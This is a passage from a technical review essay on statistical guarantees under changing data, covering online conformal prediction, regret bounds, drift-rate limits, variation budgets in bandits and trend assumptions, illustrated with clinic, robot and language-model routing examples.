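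The method did much better than this on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of stock prices and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. With a fixed error rate, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage stayed within the variation expected from chance for the four stocks they highlight, which they chose because the fixed method had failed on them. They report good results for all 12 stocks they examined. These markets evidently didn't behave like the worst case, but others might, and a two-year average can hide shorter periods of poor coverage.

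*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* concludes that, for arbitrary sequences, long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for. Guaranteeing coverage on each day requires some limit on the drift, as with the weighted intervals in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022).

Insisting on the long-run average can even make coverage on individual days worse. Suppose a forecaster's intervals have exactly a 90% chance of being right each day, independently of other days. Its number of misses has a standard deviation of about 30 over 10,000 days and 300 over a million. A method that must always stay within 181 misses of its target will then have to widen or narrow intervals that already have the right coverage, just to offset luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found how tight the limit can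 be before this harms performance. If the permitted error in the average after T days shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can satisfy the limit on every sequence and still learn about as fast as ordinary conformal prediction when the data turn out to be stationary. Any tighter limit makes its daily coverage less accurate on stationary data.

Making smaller corrections over time can reduce the fluctuation. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) applies the corrections directly to the width of the interval and proves a similar bound for any data. If forecast errors lie between 0 and 1 and the step size on day t is 1/√t, the average is within 0.02 of its target after 10,000 days.

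### Nine full ranges and an empty set

A forecaster can reach 90% coverage without using any data. It reports the full range of possible scores for nine days and the empty set on the tenth, then repeats. After 10,000 days, exactly 9,000 of its sets have contained the true score, which is closer to the target than Gibbs and Candès can guarantee, but its coverage on any given day is either 100% or 0%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline and describes its sets as practically useless.

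Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that measuring regret can reveal how poor this forecaster is. They give each interval a loss that depends on its radius, the distance it extends on either side of the forecast. For 90% coverage, each unit by which the radius is too small adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it is too large adds 0.1. Suppose a radius of 0.2 would have been exactly right every day. A full range with radius 1 then has a loss of 0.08, and an empty set, treated as radius 0, has a loss of 0.18. The trivial forecaster's loss averages 0.09 a day, or 900 over 10,000 days, while a fixed radius of 0.2 has no loss. The regret of Gibbs and Candès's method grows only in proportion to √T if the step size is suitable.

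Small regret and the right long-run coverage together rule out this trick, but they don't guarantee that any single interval is reliable. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) criticizes long-run coverage for this, and adds that regret for arbitrary data often has no direct connection to the probability that the next interval is right.

### Accumulated risk in language models

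Some language models can work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing time than answering at once. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends hard queries to such a "thinking" model and easy ones to a non-thinking model. The non-thinking model answers first, and its answer is given an uncertainty score. If the score is below a threshold, the system usually keeps that answer. Otherwise it calls the thinking model. The loss measures how far the system's answer falls short of the thinking model's, and the user sets a tolerance ε for it.

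The system chooses the threshold with a betting game. For each candidate threshold, it keeps an imaginary fund that grows when the estimated loss is below ε and shrinks when it is above ε. If the threshold's expected loss is above ε, the bets are unfavourable, so the fund has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. Tenfold growth is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe.

If all queries come from one fixed distribution, Yu and colleagues can guarantee with 90% probability that the expected loss on a new query never exceeds ε. For an arbitrary stream of queries, they require more growth, for example 200-fold with 20 equally weighted thresholds, and the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average expected loss that the current threshold would have caused on the queries so far, with more weight on queries where the bet was larger.

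Suppose the bets are equal and ε is 0.08. A threshold with an expected loss of 0.02 on each of 9,000 queries and 0.50 on each of the next 1,000 has an average expected loss of 0.068. It satisfies the guarantee even though the system did badly on the last 1,000 queries and may do as badly on the next one.

In one of their experiments, the queries became harder over time. A threshold fixed in advance let the average loss exceed the tolerance of 0.05, whereas the adaptive method kept it below. On another mixture of queries, with a tolerance of 0.08, the adaptive method called the thinking model for only 19% of them. However, Yu and colleagues recommend the more efficient version for practical use even when queries change, because it also kept the loss within limits in their tests. But their theorem for that version assumes a fixed distribution.

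### Feedback after each step

All these methods correct themselves, so they need feedback on their performance. Hedge needs the loss of every rule, even those with little weight. When the rules make forecasts, one measured score is enough to grade all ten, but when they choose doses, the clinic sees only the result of the dose it gave. Arora and colleagues quote a bound of √(7TK ln K) for a standard algorithm with this limited feedback. For ten choices and 10,000 days, that is about 1,270, roughly twelve times the bound for Hedge.

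Gibbs and Candès's update requires knowing whether the last interval contained the true value. The system that Yu and colleagues describe can compute a loss only when it calls the thinking model, so it also calls that model for a random share of the easy queries and gives those results extra weight.

A clinic that must decide today about day 1,100 has no such opportunity. If it can't revise the decision, the scores it sees before then are of no use. The same problem arises with a treatment whose side effects take ten years to appear.

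### Harms that an average can absorb

An average suits losses that are each small and that later gains can offset. If a power company buys slightly too much electricity one day and forecasts well for the next month, it has lost a little money. A missed interval may also do little harm if a nurse measures the patient's glucose anyway.

Other losses don't cancel this way. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an AI assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check. The contract applies continuously, so a cluster of failures among the first thousand answers is a breach even if the next hundred thousand are good. Their method bounds the failure rate at every moment, up to a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. But the proof requires assumptions about the change, including a limit on how much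 the failure risk may drift.

Irreversible harm is the extreme case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as larger disasters. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on day t, given that none has happened before, the probability of avoiding it throughout is the product

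μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Even a daily risk of 0.001 makes catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 days, because the probability of avoiding it is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe over that period, the daily risk must be about 1 in 195,000. The average regret of 0.011 per day that Hedge allows is about 2,000 times larger than that.

Regret bounds such as Hedge's are sublinear, meaning that total regret can keep growing, but only more slowly than the number of days. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total extra probability of catastrophe to approach 0 as the planned period gets longer. Trial and error can't achieve this, because an untried action might be fatal. In unfamiliar situations, their algorithm queries a mentor, such as a supervising doctor, about what to do.

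They prove that a mentor isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They get a positive result by assuming that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They note that, when the policy is fixed, the second assumption also limits how much the risks of actions can change over time.

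## How does a limit on the speed of change restore a guarantee?

Suppose the clinic knows from physiology and from other patients that this patient's body changes slowly. Formally, the total variation distance between the distributions of any two consecutive days is at most Δ, the drift rate. This means that no event's probability can change by more than Δ overnight. If Δ = 0.0001, an event with a 5% chance today has between a 4.99% and a 5.01% chance tomorrow. The examples below use this value unless stated otherwise.

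This assumption rules out the case of patients A and B, who had the same record for 1,000 days and then scored 1 and 0. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy's performance can change by at most Δ per day. If performance was 0.80 on day 1,000, it is at least 0.7999 on day 1,001.

But the clinic doesn't know the performance on day 1,000. It has only one score from that day, and scores vary a good deal by chance. Averaging in earlier scores reduces the effect of chance, but the body was slightly different when each was taken, and the difference may be larger for older scores.

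### How many days to average

The average of the last r scores has two sources of error. The sampling error, which is due to chance, shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. The drift error can grow with r, because performance j days ago may differ from today's by jΔ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the total, up to constant factors, as

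error ≈ √(ν/r) + rΔ

Here ν measures the complexity of what the analyst wants to learn. For a class of yes-or-no rules it is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. The average score of a single policy behaves like ν = 1. Setting all constants to 1, the errors are:

| Days averaged (r) | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
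|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 292 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

If nothing changed, 10,000 days would give by far the best estimate. With drift, the error bound for 10,000 days is vacuous because it is at least 1, and an estimate between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than that.

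To find the best window, set the derivative of the total with respect to r to zero. This gives

r = (ν / 4Δ²)^(1/3), with a total error of about 1.9 × (νΔ)^(1/3)

For ν = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the window r is about 290 and the error is about 0.09. Halving or doubling the window adds only about 0.01 to the error. The drift rate matters more, but the error grows only with its cube root, so halving the error requires a drift eight times slower.

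A richer class of rules requires a longer window, which includes older data. With ν = 10, the best window is about 630 days and the error is 0.19. But the estimates are then accurate for every rule in the class at once, so an algorithm can search the class for a good one.

For an actual guarantee the constants matter, and Hoeffding's inequality supplies them. If m is the average of the last r scores and the days are independent, then with probability at least 95% the performance h days from now is at least

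m − √(ln 20 / 2r) − (h + (r − 1)/2) Δ

The last term is the drift rate multiplied by the average number of days between each day in the window and the day in question. For tomorrow, the best window is about 530 days. If the scores in that window average 0.80, the lower bound is 0.72. When the clinic assumed that nothing changed, the same average over 1,000 days gave a lower bound of 0.76.

A clinic with a threshold of 0.75 can't go ahead on this evidence, and waiting for more data won't help, because older scores drop out of the window as new ones come in. To go ahead, the clinic would need an average score of about 0.83. It must also fix the window before it looks at the scores, since picking whichever window gives the highest bound would raise the error rate. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm uses the data to choose a window almost as well as if Δ were known, but it doesn't give the value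 of Δ.

### A decline too slow to notice

No method can do much better than averaging. Suppose patient C's performance has always been 0.5. Patient D's was also 0.5 until 464 days ago, but has fallen by 0.0001 a day since then, to about 0.454 today. D's average over those 464 days is only 0.023 below C's. If each day's score is either 0 or 1, chance alone gives the average of 464 scores a standard deviation of 0.023. The clinic therefore can't reliably tell which patient it has, and any estimate of today's performance will be off by at least 0.023 for one of them.

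The cube root comes from the same comparison. At drift rate Δ, a difference of size d takes d/Δ days to develop, and detecting it takes about 1/d² days of scores. A smaller difference does less harm, and a larger one develops slowly enough that the scores collected in the meantime are sufficient to detect it. The worst case is when the two times are equal, at d³ = Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal credit the rate (νΔ)^(1/3) to a 1998 paper by Long and note that it is tight, so other methods can improve only the constant.

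### Further ahead

For a forecast h days ahead, the clinic must add hΔ to the error bound, because performance may keep moving in the same direction after the record ends. This term doesn't depend on r, so the best window stays the same. An analyst who ignores the record and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so once the error bound reaches 0.5, the record no longer improves the guarantee. The table shows when that happens for ν = 1.

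| Drift rate per day | Best window (days) | Error today | Days ahead until the error reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,357 | 0.04 | 46,000 |
| 0.0001 | 292 | 0.09 | 4,100 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.19 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.41 | 9 |

A drift ten times faster shortens the useful horizon by more than a factor of ten, because the error today also grows.

A safety guarantee usually expires much sooner than that. The clinic's lower bound of 0.72 falls by 0.01 every 100 days, so it stays above a threshold of 0.70 for about 200 days. After that, the clinic needs new scores.

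No method can avoid the term hΔ. Suppose two patients have the same record, but from day 1,001 one improves by Δ a day while the other declines by Δ a day. After h days they differ by 2hΔ. By the two-patient argument, the worst-case expected error is at least half that difference, or hΔ.

Capponi and colleagues prove a version of this for forecasting models. They use their two environments, which have identical training data but opposite final returns (+1 and −1) after one rare value of the predictors. If that value has probability p, the final period in each environment is at total variation distance p from the past. Whatever number f the model forecasts for the rare value, either (f − 1)² or (f + 1)² is at least 1, so the expected squared error in one of the environments is at least p. If the change can be as large as V, setting p to the smaller of V and 1/4 makes the unavoidable error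 at least V/4.

Their upper bound for a model trained on a window of past data consists of the error of the best model in the class, the sampling error, and a term proportional to the largest distance between the present distribution and any distribution in the window. The lower bound has the same three parts, so a tighter analysis could not remove the drift term. Both bounds are for squared error, so their exponents differ from the cube root above.

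### Simple models for fast change

Capponi and colleagues also show how drift affects the choice of model. In their example, the expected return is a straight line plus a small wave of height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η in each period. A linear model learns quickly but can't represent the wave, which adds γ² to its squared error. With a window of k periods and constants set to 1, the rest of its error is 1/k + kη. A more flexible model can represent the wave but learns more slowly, with an error of k^(−2/3) + kη.

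With η = 0.0001, the linear model does best with 100 periods and has an error of 0.02 + γ². The flexible model does best with about 200 periods and has an error of 0.05, so it is more accurate only if γ² is above about 0.03. If the drift is a hundred times slower, this threshold falls to about 0.006. Fast change therefore favours simple models, even when a complex one would describe each moment more accurately.

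Their data on 17 US industry portfolios are consistent with this. In each of three recessions between 1990 and 2009, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the whole history in more than half of the industries. Capponi and colleagues then tested a procedure that chooses both the model and the window as it goes along. They scored it by its out-of-sample R², the fraction by which its squared error is lower than that of always forecasting a return of 0. From 1990 to 2016 its R² was 0.049, against 0.043 for the best method with a fixed validation window. In the short 1990 recession around the Gulf War, it was 0.027, against −0.031 for a method that used all available history to choose its model.

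Using only recent data doesn't always work best in a crisis, though. Of the three fixed validation windows, the shortest did best in 1990, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2008. Capponi and colleagues suggest that crisis data are noisy, so a longer window can steady the comparison between models, and that an earlier crisis may resemble the present one more than last year does. Nobody knew a limit on the drift in these markets, so the results describe past performance but don't guarantee future performance.

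### A budget for the total change

A daily speed limit rules out sudden jumps, which do occur in practice. Another option is to limit the total change over the whole period and let the environment spend it as it likes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi use such a variation budget in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). In a bandit problem, a learner picks one of K actions at each of T steps and sees only the reward of the action it picked. If μₜ(a) is the expected reward of action a at step t, the budget V requires that

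Σₜ maxₐ | μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a) | ≤ V

With V = 1, an action's expected reward could fall from 1 to 0 over thousands of steps, or it could do so in a single step and then stay at 0.

The regret here compares the learner with a rival that takes the best action at every single step. That is a much harder comparison than the best fixed choice, which Hedge competes with. Besbes and colleagues prove that the regret in the worst case is at least of the order of

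(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

and they give an algorithm that achieves this up to a factor that depends only weakly on K. For two actions, V = 1 and 10,000 steps, the expression is about 585, or 0.058 per step. For a million steps with the same budget, it is only 0.013 per step.

Their algorithm handles change by restarting Exp3 from scratch at regular intervals. Exp3 is a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the reward of their own action. In the example with 10,000 steps, the algorithm restarts it every 518 steps. A restart throws away useful knowledge if little has changed. Without restarts, however, Exp3 is guaranteed to do well only compared with the best fixed action, which may be a poor one for much of the time.

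The proof of the lower bound uses differences that are hard to detect, as in the example of patients C and D. It divides the period into batches, and in each batch one randomly chosen action has an expected reward of 1/2 + ε while the others have 1/2. With batches of 464 steps and ε = 0.046, the learner can't reliably identify the better action before the batch ends and a new one is chosen at random. About 21 changes of 0.046 use up a budget of 1.

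If the budget V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. With two actions, a budget of 0.0001 per step gives a regret of about 0.058 per step, however long the learner runs. The regret per step again scales with the cube root of the drift rate, because a constant drift rate Δ is the same as a budget of ΔT. The average regret approaches 0 only if the environment changes less and less per step over the long run.

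A variation budget also gives a weaker safety guarantee than a speed limit. A budget of 1 permits patient B's collapse on day 1,001, as long as nothing similar happens later, so it guarantees nothing about that day. It only limits how often such days can occur, and therefore how much they can add to the total.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the effect of change from the effect of noise. Zhang adds a second budget, Q, for the total variance of the rewards. With A actions and a variation budget B, the best achievable regret is, up to a logarithmic factor and never more than T,

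A + √(AQ) + (AQBT)^(1/3) + √(AT) × min{B, √B}

For two actions, B = 1 and 10,000 steps, with all constants set to 1, this is about 580 when the rewards are as noisy as possible and still about 140 when there is no noise. Even without noise, the learner has to keep trying the other actions, because perfect measurements of the chosen action don't reveal whether another one has become better. A clinic with an exact glucose meter would have the same problem with doses it no longer prescribes.

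With a small budget, the learner needs less of this monitoring. Suppose there is no noise, B = 0.1, and two actions start with rewards of 0.80 and 0.55. The first can fall only to 0.70 and the second can rise only to 0.65, so the learner can discard the second for good. But if the true variation is larger than B, the learner may have discarded an action that later becomes the best.

### Weighted conformal prediction

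Intervals for single scores can also trust recent data more. Barber and colleagues give the forecast error from each past day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. They make the interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of the total weight, whereas an ordinary conformal interval would cover 90% of the past errors. The new day's error is still unknown, so they treat it as infinitely large and give it a weight of 1.

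Their theorem limits the coverage gap, the amount by which the true coverage can fall short of the target:

coverage gap ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here Z is the whole sequence of data including the new day, Zⁱ is the same sequence with day i and the new day swapped, and d is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two days changes no probabilities, so every distance is 0 and so is the gap. Weighting therefore does not reduce coverage when nothing has changed, though it can widen the intervals.

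For independent days, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of day i and the new day. If the drift rate is Δ and each weight is a factor ρ smaller than the next day's, the formula becomes

coverage gap ≤ 2Δ / (1 − ρ)

With Δ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the gap is at most 0.02. An interval with a target of 90% therefore has coverage of at least 88%, and a clinic that needs 90% can aim for 92%. Predicting 100 steps ahead instead of one puts every past day 99 steps further away, which adds about two percentage points to the maximum gap.

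With equal weights on 10,000 days, the same calculation allows a coverage gap of up to 1, so it guarantees nothing. Barber and colleagues' slightly sharper inequality for independent data lowers this bound to about 0.67, but that still guarantees only 23% coverage for a "90%" interval.

These figures are worst cases. A tighter form of the theorem counts only changes in the distribution of the forecast errors. If shoppers get older but a model predicts their purchases as well as before, the error distribution stays the same and so does coverage, even though the raw data has drifted.

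Smaller values of ρ reduce the gap further but leave less usable data. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) measure the amount left by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, once the weights are scaled to sum to 1. For a long record, it is 199 days when ρ = 0.99 and 19 days when ρ = 0.9. With ρ = 0.9, a 90% interval has to cover the whole range, because the unseen new day carries at least 10% of the total weight. An interval can be informative only if 1 − ρ is smaller than the target error rate α.

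### After a sudden change

Decaying weights also help with changepoints, where the distribution jumps to a new one and then stays there. Barber and colleagues show that if the last changepoint was k days ago, the coverage gap is at most ρ^k, even if the older data have nothing in common with the new. With ρ = 0.99, the gap is at most 0.37 after 100 days, 0.05 after 300 and 0.01 after about 460. A nominal 90% interval is therefore guaranteed at least 53% coverage after 100 days and 85% after 300.

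On the day of the change, k is 0 and the bound is vacuous. So the changepoint result gives a guarantee about tomorrow only if we know that no jump will happen before then.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two changepoints, using ρ = 0.99 and a coverage target of 90%. Unweighted intervals covered 83.5% of the outcomes on average, and weighted ones covered 88.4%. After they also gave recent data more weight when fitting the forecasting model, coverage rose to 90.6% and the intervals were about a third narrower than the unweighted ones.

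An experiment used electricity market records from the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria between 1996 and 1999. The task was to use the price and demand in each state to predict how much electricity flowed between them. To remove the daily cycle, Barber and colleagues kept only records from 9 a.m. to noon, which left 3,444 time points.

| Method (target 90%) | Coverage, original order | Average width | Coverage, shuffled order |
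|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Weighted intervals | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Weighted intervals and weighted model | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

The shuffled data served as a control, because shuffling makes the data exchangeable. The unweighted method reached its target on the shuffled data, so the order of the original data must have caused the shortfall. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the flow between the states was harder to predict. Coverage was below the overall figure of 85.2% for a long stretch, then recovered.

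Here too, nobody knew the drift rate, so the theorem didn't guarantee 89%. The experiment does show that a simple choice of weights, the same as in the simulations, can work well on data that drift in an unknown way. Barber and colleagues suggest that a rough idea of the kind of change is often enough to choose the weights, but stating a guaranteed coverage still requires a number for Δ.

### Dependent data, missing labels and models that keep learning

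The calculations so far assumed that days are independent, which isn't true of real patients. Brock and Nagler relax this assumption for models fitted to weighted data. They split a model's error into a learning error, caused by limited data, and a drift error, caused by fitting the model to past conditions. Their bound on the learning error allows days to depend on one another as long as the dependence fades over time. It also holds for many weightings at once, so an analyst may choose the weights by testing them on past data. The drift error still depends on how the environment changes.

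The total variation distance in these bounds is also impractical to estimate from samples. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, replace it with quantities computable from unlabelled data in the new environment. A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest, even when the true label is unknown. They use this range to derive a limit on the coverage gap, then choose the weights that minimize it.

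The limit applies to the average gap over all target levels from 0% to 100%, so the gap at 90% can exceed the limit. The method also needs data from the new environment. A hospital that has received this month's scans can use it while waiting for the diagnoses, but it can't help with a forecast for next month.

The model may also change, for instance when a company keeps fine-tuning a language model on new conversations. Standard conformal methods compare all past errors under one fixed model. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) instead scores each new observation with the current model before training on it. To decide whether a possible outcome belongs in the prediction set, the method compares it with each past observation, using the model that scored that observation. The set excludes outcomes that look more unusual than nearly all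 past observations.

For exchangeable data, the coverage is at least 1 − 2α, no matter how training changes the model. If the target is 90%, coverage is therefore guaranteed to be at least 80%, and the guarantee is closer to 90% if training is stable. Cheng and colleagues also extend the result to data that drifts mildly.

### Rare failures

As Barber and colleagues point out, the gap is added to the error rate, which matters most when the target error rate is very low. A gap of 0.02 does little harm to a 90% interval, but if α is 0.001, the same gap means that errors may be 21 times as frequent as intended.

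Changing the weights doesn't solve this. An informative interval needs 1 − ρ to be below α, and keeping the gap 2Δ/(1 − ρ) below α as well then requires

Δ < α² / 2

The drift rate has to be below 0.005 per day for α = 0.1 and below 0.0000005 per day for α = 0.001. An analyst needs thousands of days of data to learn about one-in-a-thousand events, and by this bound almost any drift makes the older data too unreliable.

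The same limit on drift gives little protection against catastrophes. A drift rate of 0.0001 allows the daily risk to rise overnight by about 20 times the 1 in 195,000 that the clinic could accept over 10,000 days. Even if the clinic knew that today's risk was zero, the risk could be 0.0001 tomorrow, 0.0002 the day after, and so on. In this worst case, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls below 95% after 32 days, although the patient's average score could drop by at most 0.0032 in that time.

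## Is it enough that the environment, or the performance, changes smoothly?

The drift rate in the last section limited how much the distribution of a whole day could change overnight. Doctors and engineers are more likely to know something about single steps, such as how much the effect of a dose on the next glucose reading can change. But a day has many steps, and a small change in each can add up to a large change in the day's score.

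Smoothness alone is not enough, because any sequence of daily scores lies on some smooth curve. Even if the scores stay at 0.80 for 1,000 days and then drop to 0, a smooth curve can fit them by falling entirely between day 1,000 and day 1,001. A useful assumption has to limit how fast things change or fix the form of the curve. Chandak and colleagues consider both in their paper on safe policy improvement. They first limit the change in the environment, find the resulting guarantee too weak, and then make an assumption about performance instead.

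### Small changes over many steps

Their Theorem 1 assumes two limits on how much the environment changes from one episode to the next. For every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most ε_P in total, which is twice the total variation distance. The expected reward changes by at most ε_R. If rewards lie between −R and R, then for every policy π

| ρ(π, k + h) − ρ(π, k) | ≤ h × ( γRε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ) )

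With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so even a tiny ε_P can matter.

Suppose a robot starts each episode in a working state that pays +1 per step, and in today's environment it never breaks down. Its performance is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In the next episode, each step brings a 0.0005 chance of a permanent breakdown, after which the robot gets −1 per step. Being broken for ever is worth −100, so the new performance V satisfies

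V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.9995 × V − 0.0005 × 100)

This gives V ≈ 90.6, a drop of 9.4. The chance of staying in the working state fell by 0.0005 and the chance of breaking down rose by 0.0005, so ε_P is 0.001. The reward in each state is unchanged, so ε_R is 0. The theorem therefore limits the change to 0.99 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 9.9, slightly more than the actual drop.

The factor is squared because 1/(1 − γ) enters the proof twice. Performance equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward per step, with earlier steps counting for more, so one factor of 100 reflects how many steps count. The other comes from the share of time the policy spends in each state. Each step can move only a little probability between states, but the effects of early moves last, so the shares can change by up to γε_P/(1 − γ) in total. In the example, the robot's share of time in the working state falls from 1 to 0.953 and its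 share in the broken state rises from 0 to 0.047, a total change of 0.094 against a limit of 0.099. The bound includes h because, for longer horizons, the proof adds up the changes between consecutive episodes.

On the report's usual scale from 0 to 1, the robot's score falls from 1 to 0.953. A total variation distance of 0.0005 per step has lowered the score by 0.047, almost 100 times as much. If the same change repeats every episode, the theorem's bound covers the whole range of possible scores after 21 episodes.

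The insulin simulator in Chandak and colleagues' experiments takes one step per minute, or 1,440 per day. With a discount factor of 1 − 1/1,440, the score can change by up to 1,439 times the total variation distance per step. To be sure the score drifts by at most 0.0001 per day, the rate used in the last section, the clinic would have to know that no event's probability in any given minute changes by more than about 0.00000007 overnight. Chandak and colleagues conclude that performance can "still fluctuate wildly" from one episode to the next unless the limits are so small that the problem is effectively stationary.

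### Could a better proof give a smaller bound?

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which their bound holds with equality. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8, and the bound is 0.2. But the example uses γ = 0, so only the first step counts and the term containing (1 − γ)² disappears. The example therefore tests only the reward term.

The missing test is in the work of Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They ask how wrong a performance estimate can be if it comes from a slightly inaccurate model of the environment. Mathematically, this is the same problem as comparing two consecutive episodes. They derive the exact worst case, which for unchanged rewards between −R and R is

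2R × ( 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)) )

For the robot this equals 9.43, exactly the drop in its performance. Their proof that the formula can't be improved uses the same kind of environment, in which one state has a small chance of leading to a permanently worse one. They also show that, for very small changes, no bound proportional to ε_P can be tighter than the original one, so the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is unavoidable.

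For larger changes, the exact formula improves on the simpler bound in Theorem 1. If the robot's chance of breaking down rises to 0.0101 per step, that bound is 200, the whole range from −100 to 100, but the robot's actual performance falls only from 100 to about 0. The bound is too high because it assumes the change keeps shifting more probability at every step, even once there is none left to shift. Still, a possible loss of half the range would rule out most safety guarantees. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to look for improvements in how a simulator learns, since a tighter analysis of this gap isn't available.

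The result also applies to choosing a policy. Lobel and Parr note that the best policy for an inaccurate model falls short of the true best policy by at most twice the error in performance. With the robot's figures, the best policy for today's environment could be up to 18.9 worse in the next episode than that episode's best policy.

### Acceleration and near-ties

The theorem counts only how much the environment changes. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, argue that the way it changes matters too. They treat the environment as moving along a continuous path and bound how far the optimal action values move. An action's optimal value is the best expected return available after taking it. Their bound has the form

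movement ≤ length/(1 − γ)² + curvature/(1 − γ)³ + switching penalty

The length is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities, and the curvature measures how much the rate of change varies. The penalty covers periods when the two best actions are almost tied, so a slight change can reverse their order.

With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies curvature by a million. This large factor doesn't make the forecast safer, because another theorem in the same paper bounds the movement by the length term alone as long as the best action stays the same. Curvature matters more for a learner that has to keep up with the changes, since its estimates go out of date faster when the drift accelerates.

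If no action's value changes by more than ε, the best action's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2ε, so another action can overtake it only if the two were within 2ε of each other. Suppose values can change by at most 9.9 per episode, as in the robot example, and the best action leads by 20. That action will still be best in the next episode, but may not be in the one after.

Zhang and colleagues also built an add-on for learning algorithms that makes smaller updates when the estimated drift or its acceleration is high. They tested it with three algorithms on four simulated control tasks with noisy drift, and it improved the final score in all 12 cases. On a spacecraft-landing task, one algorithm's final score rose from 105 to 263. The add-on estimates drift from recent experience, so it helps an algorithm adapt but puts no limit on how much the environment could change next.

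### A trend in performance

Chandak and colleagues point out that in many applications a policy's performance is much steadier than the worst case in their theorem. A treatment's effect on a patient usually changes gradually, as does the quality of a robot's movements while its battery ages. So they make an assumption about performance directly. For every policy there are fixed coefficients w₁ to w_d such that

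ρ(π, i) = w₁φ₁(i) + … + w_dφ_d(i) for every episode i from 1 to k + h

The analyst chooses the functions φ in advance. A single constant function gives a horizontal line, which matches the usual assumption that nothing changes. Adding the episode number allows any straight line, and sines and cosines allow repeating waves. Performance in an episode may deviate from the curve by random noise, provided the noise averages zero and is independent between episodes.

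They call this assumption "smooth performance", but it is much stronger than smoothness, because the same coefficients must apply to the past and the future. This rules out the case of patients A and B, who have identical pasts but opposite futures. The assumption is also stronger than a speed limit. If the clinic knew today's performance exactly, a speed limit would still let tomorrow's be slightly higher or lower, and older scores would not narrow that range. With a straight-line trend, two exact scores determine all future ones.

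Suppose a policy scored 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72 in the last five episodes, and the clinic requires at least 0.70. The average is 0.76, so the policy passes a test that assumes no change. But a straight line through the scores falls by 0.02 per episode, which gives 0.70 in the next episode and 0.68 in the one after, so the policy fails a test based on the predicted score two episodes ahead.

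The forecast of 0.68 is a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Because the first weight is negative, a better score in the first episode would lower the forecast. In their paper on optimizing for the future, Chandak and colleagues explain that negative weights make it possible to detect a trend. A policy that has always scored below its rival but is improving faster may soon overtake it, and no average of past scores can predict this, however much weight it gives to recent ones.

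These weights also amplify noise. If the scores have independent random errors of the same size, this forecast's error is three times that of the simple average. With a long record, a straight-line forecast for the next episode is about twice as noisy as the average. Chandak and colleagues prove that the forecast is still right on average if the environment is stationary, so fitting an unnecessary trend only adds noise.

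In return, the straight-line assumption makes more data useful for long-range forecasts. If the assumption is true and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a forecast for 100 days ahead has a standard deviation of about 0.015 with 1,000 days of data and 0.004 with 10,000 days. If the clinic assumes only a speed limit of Δ = 0.0001, the worst-case error 100 days ahead is at least 0.01, however much data it has.

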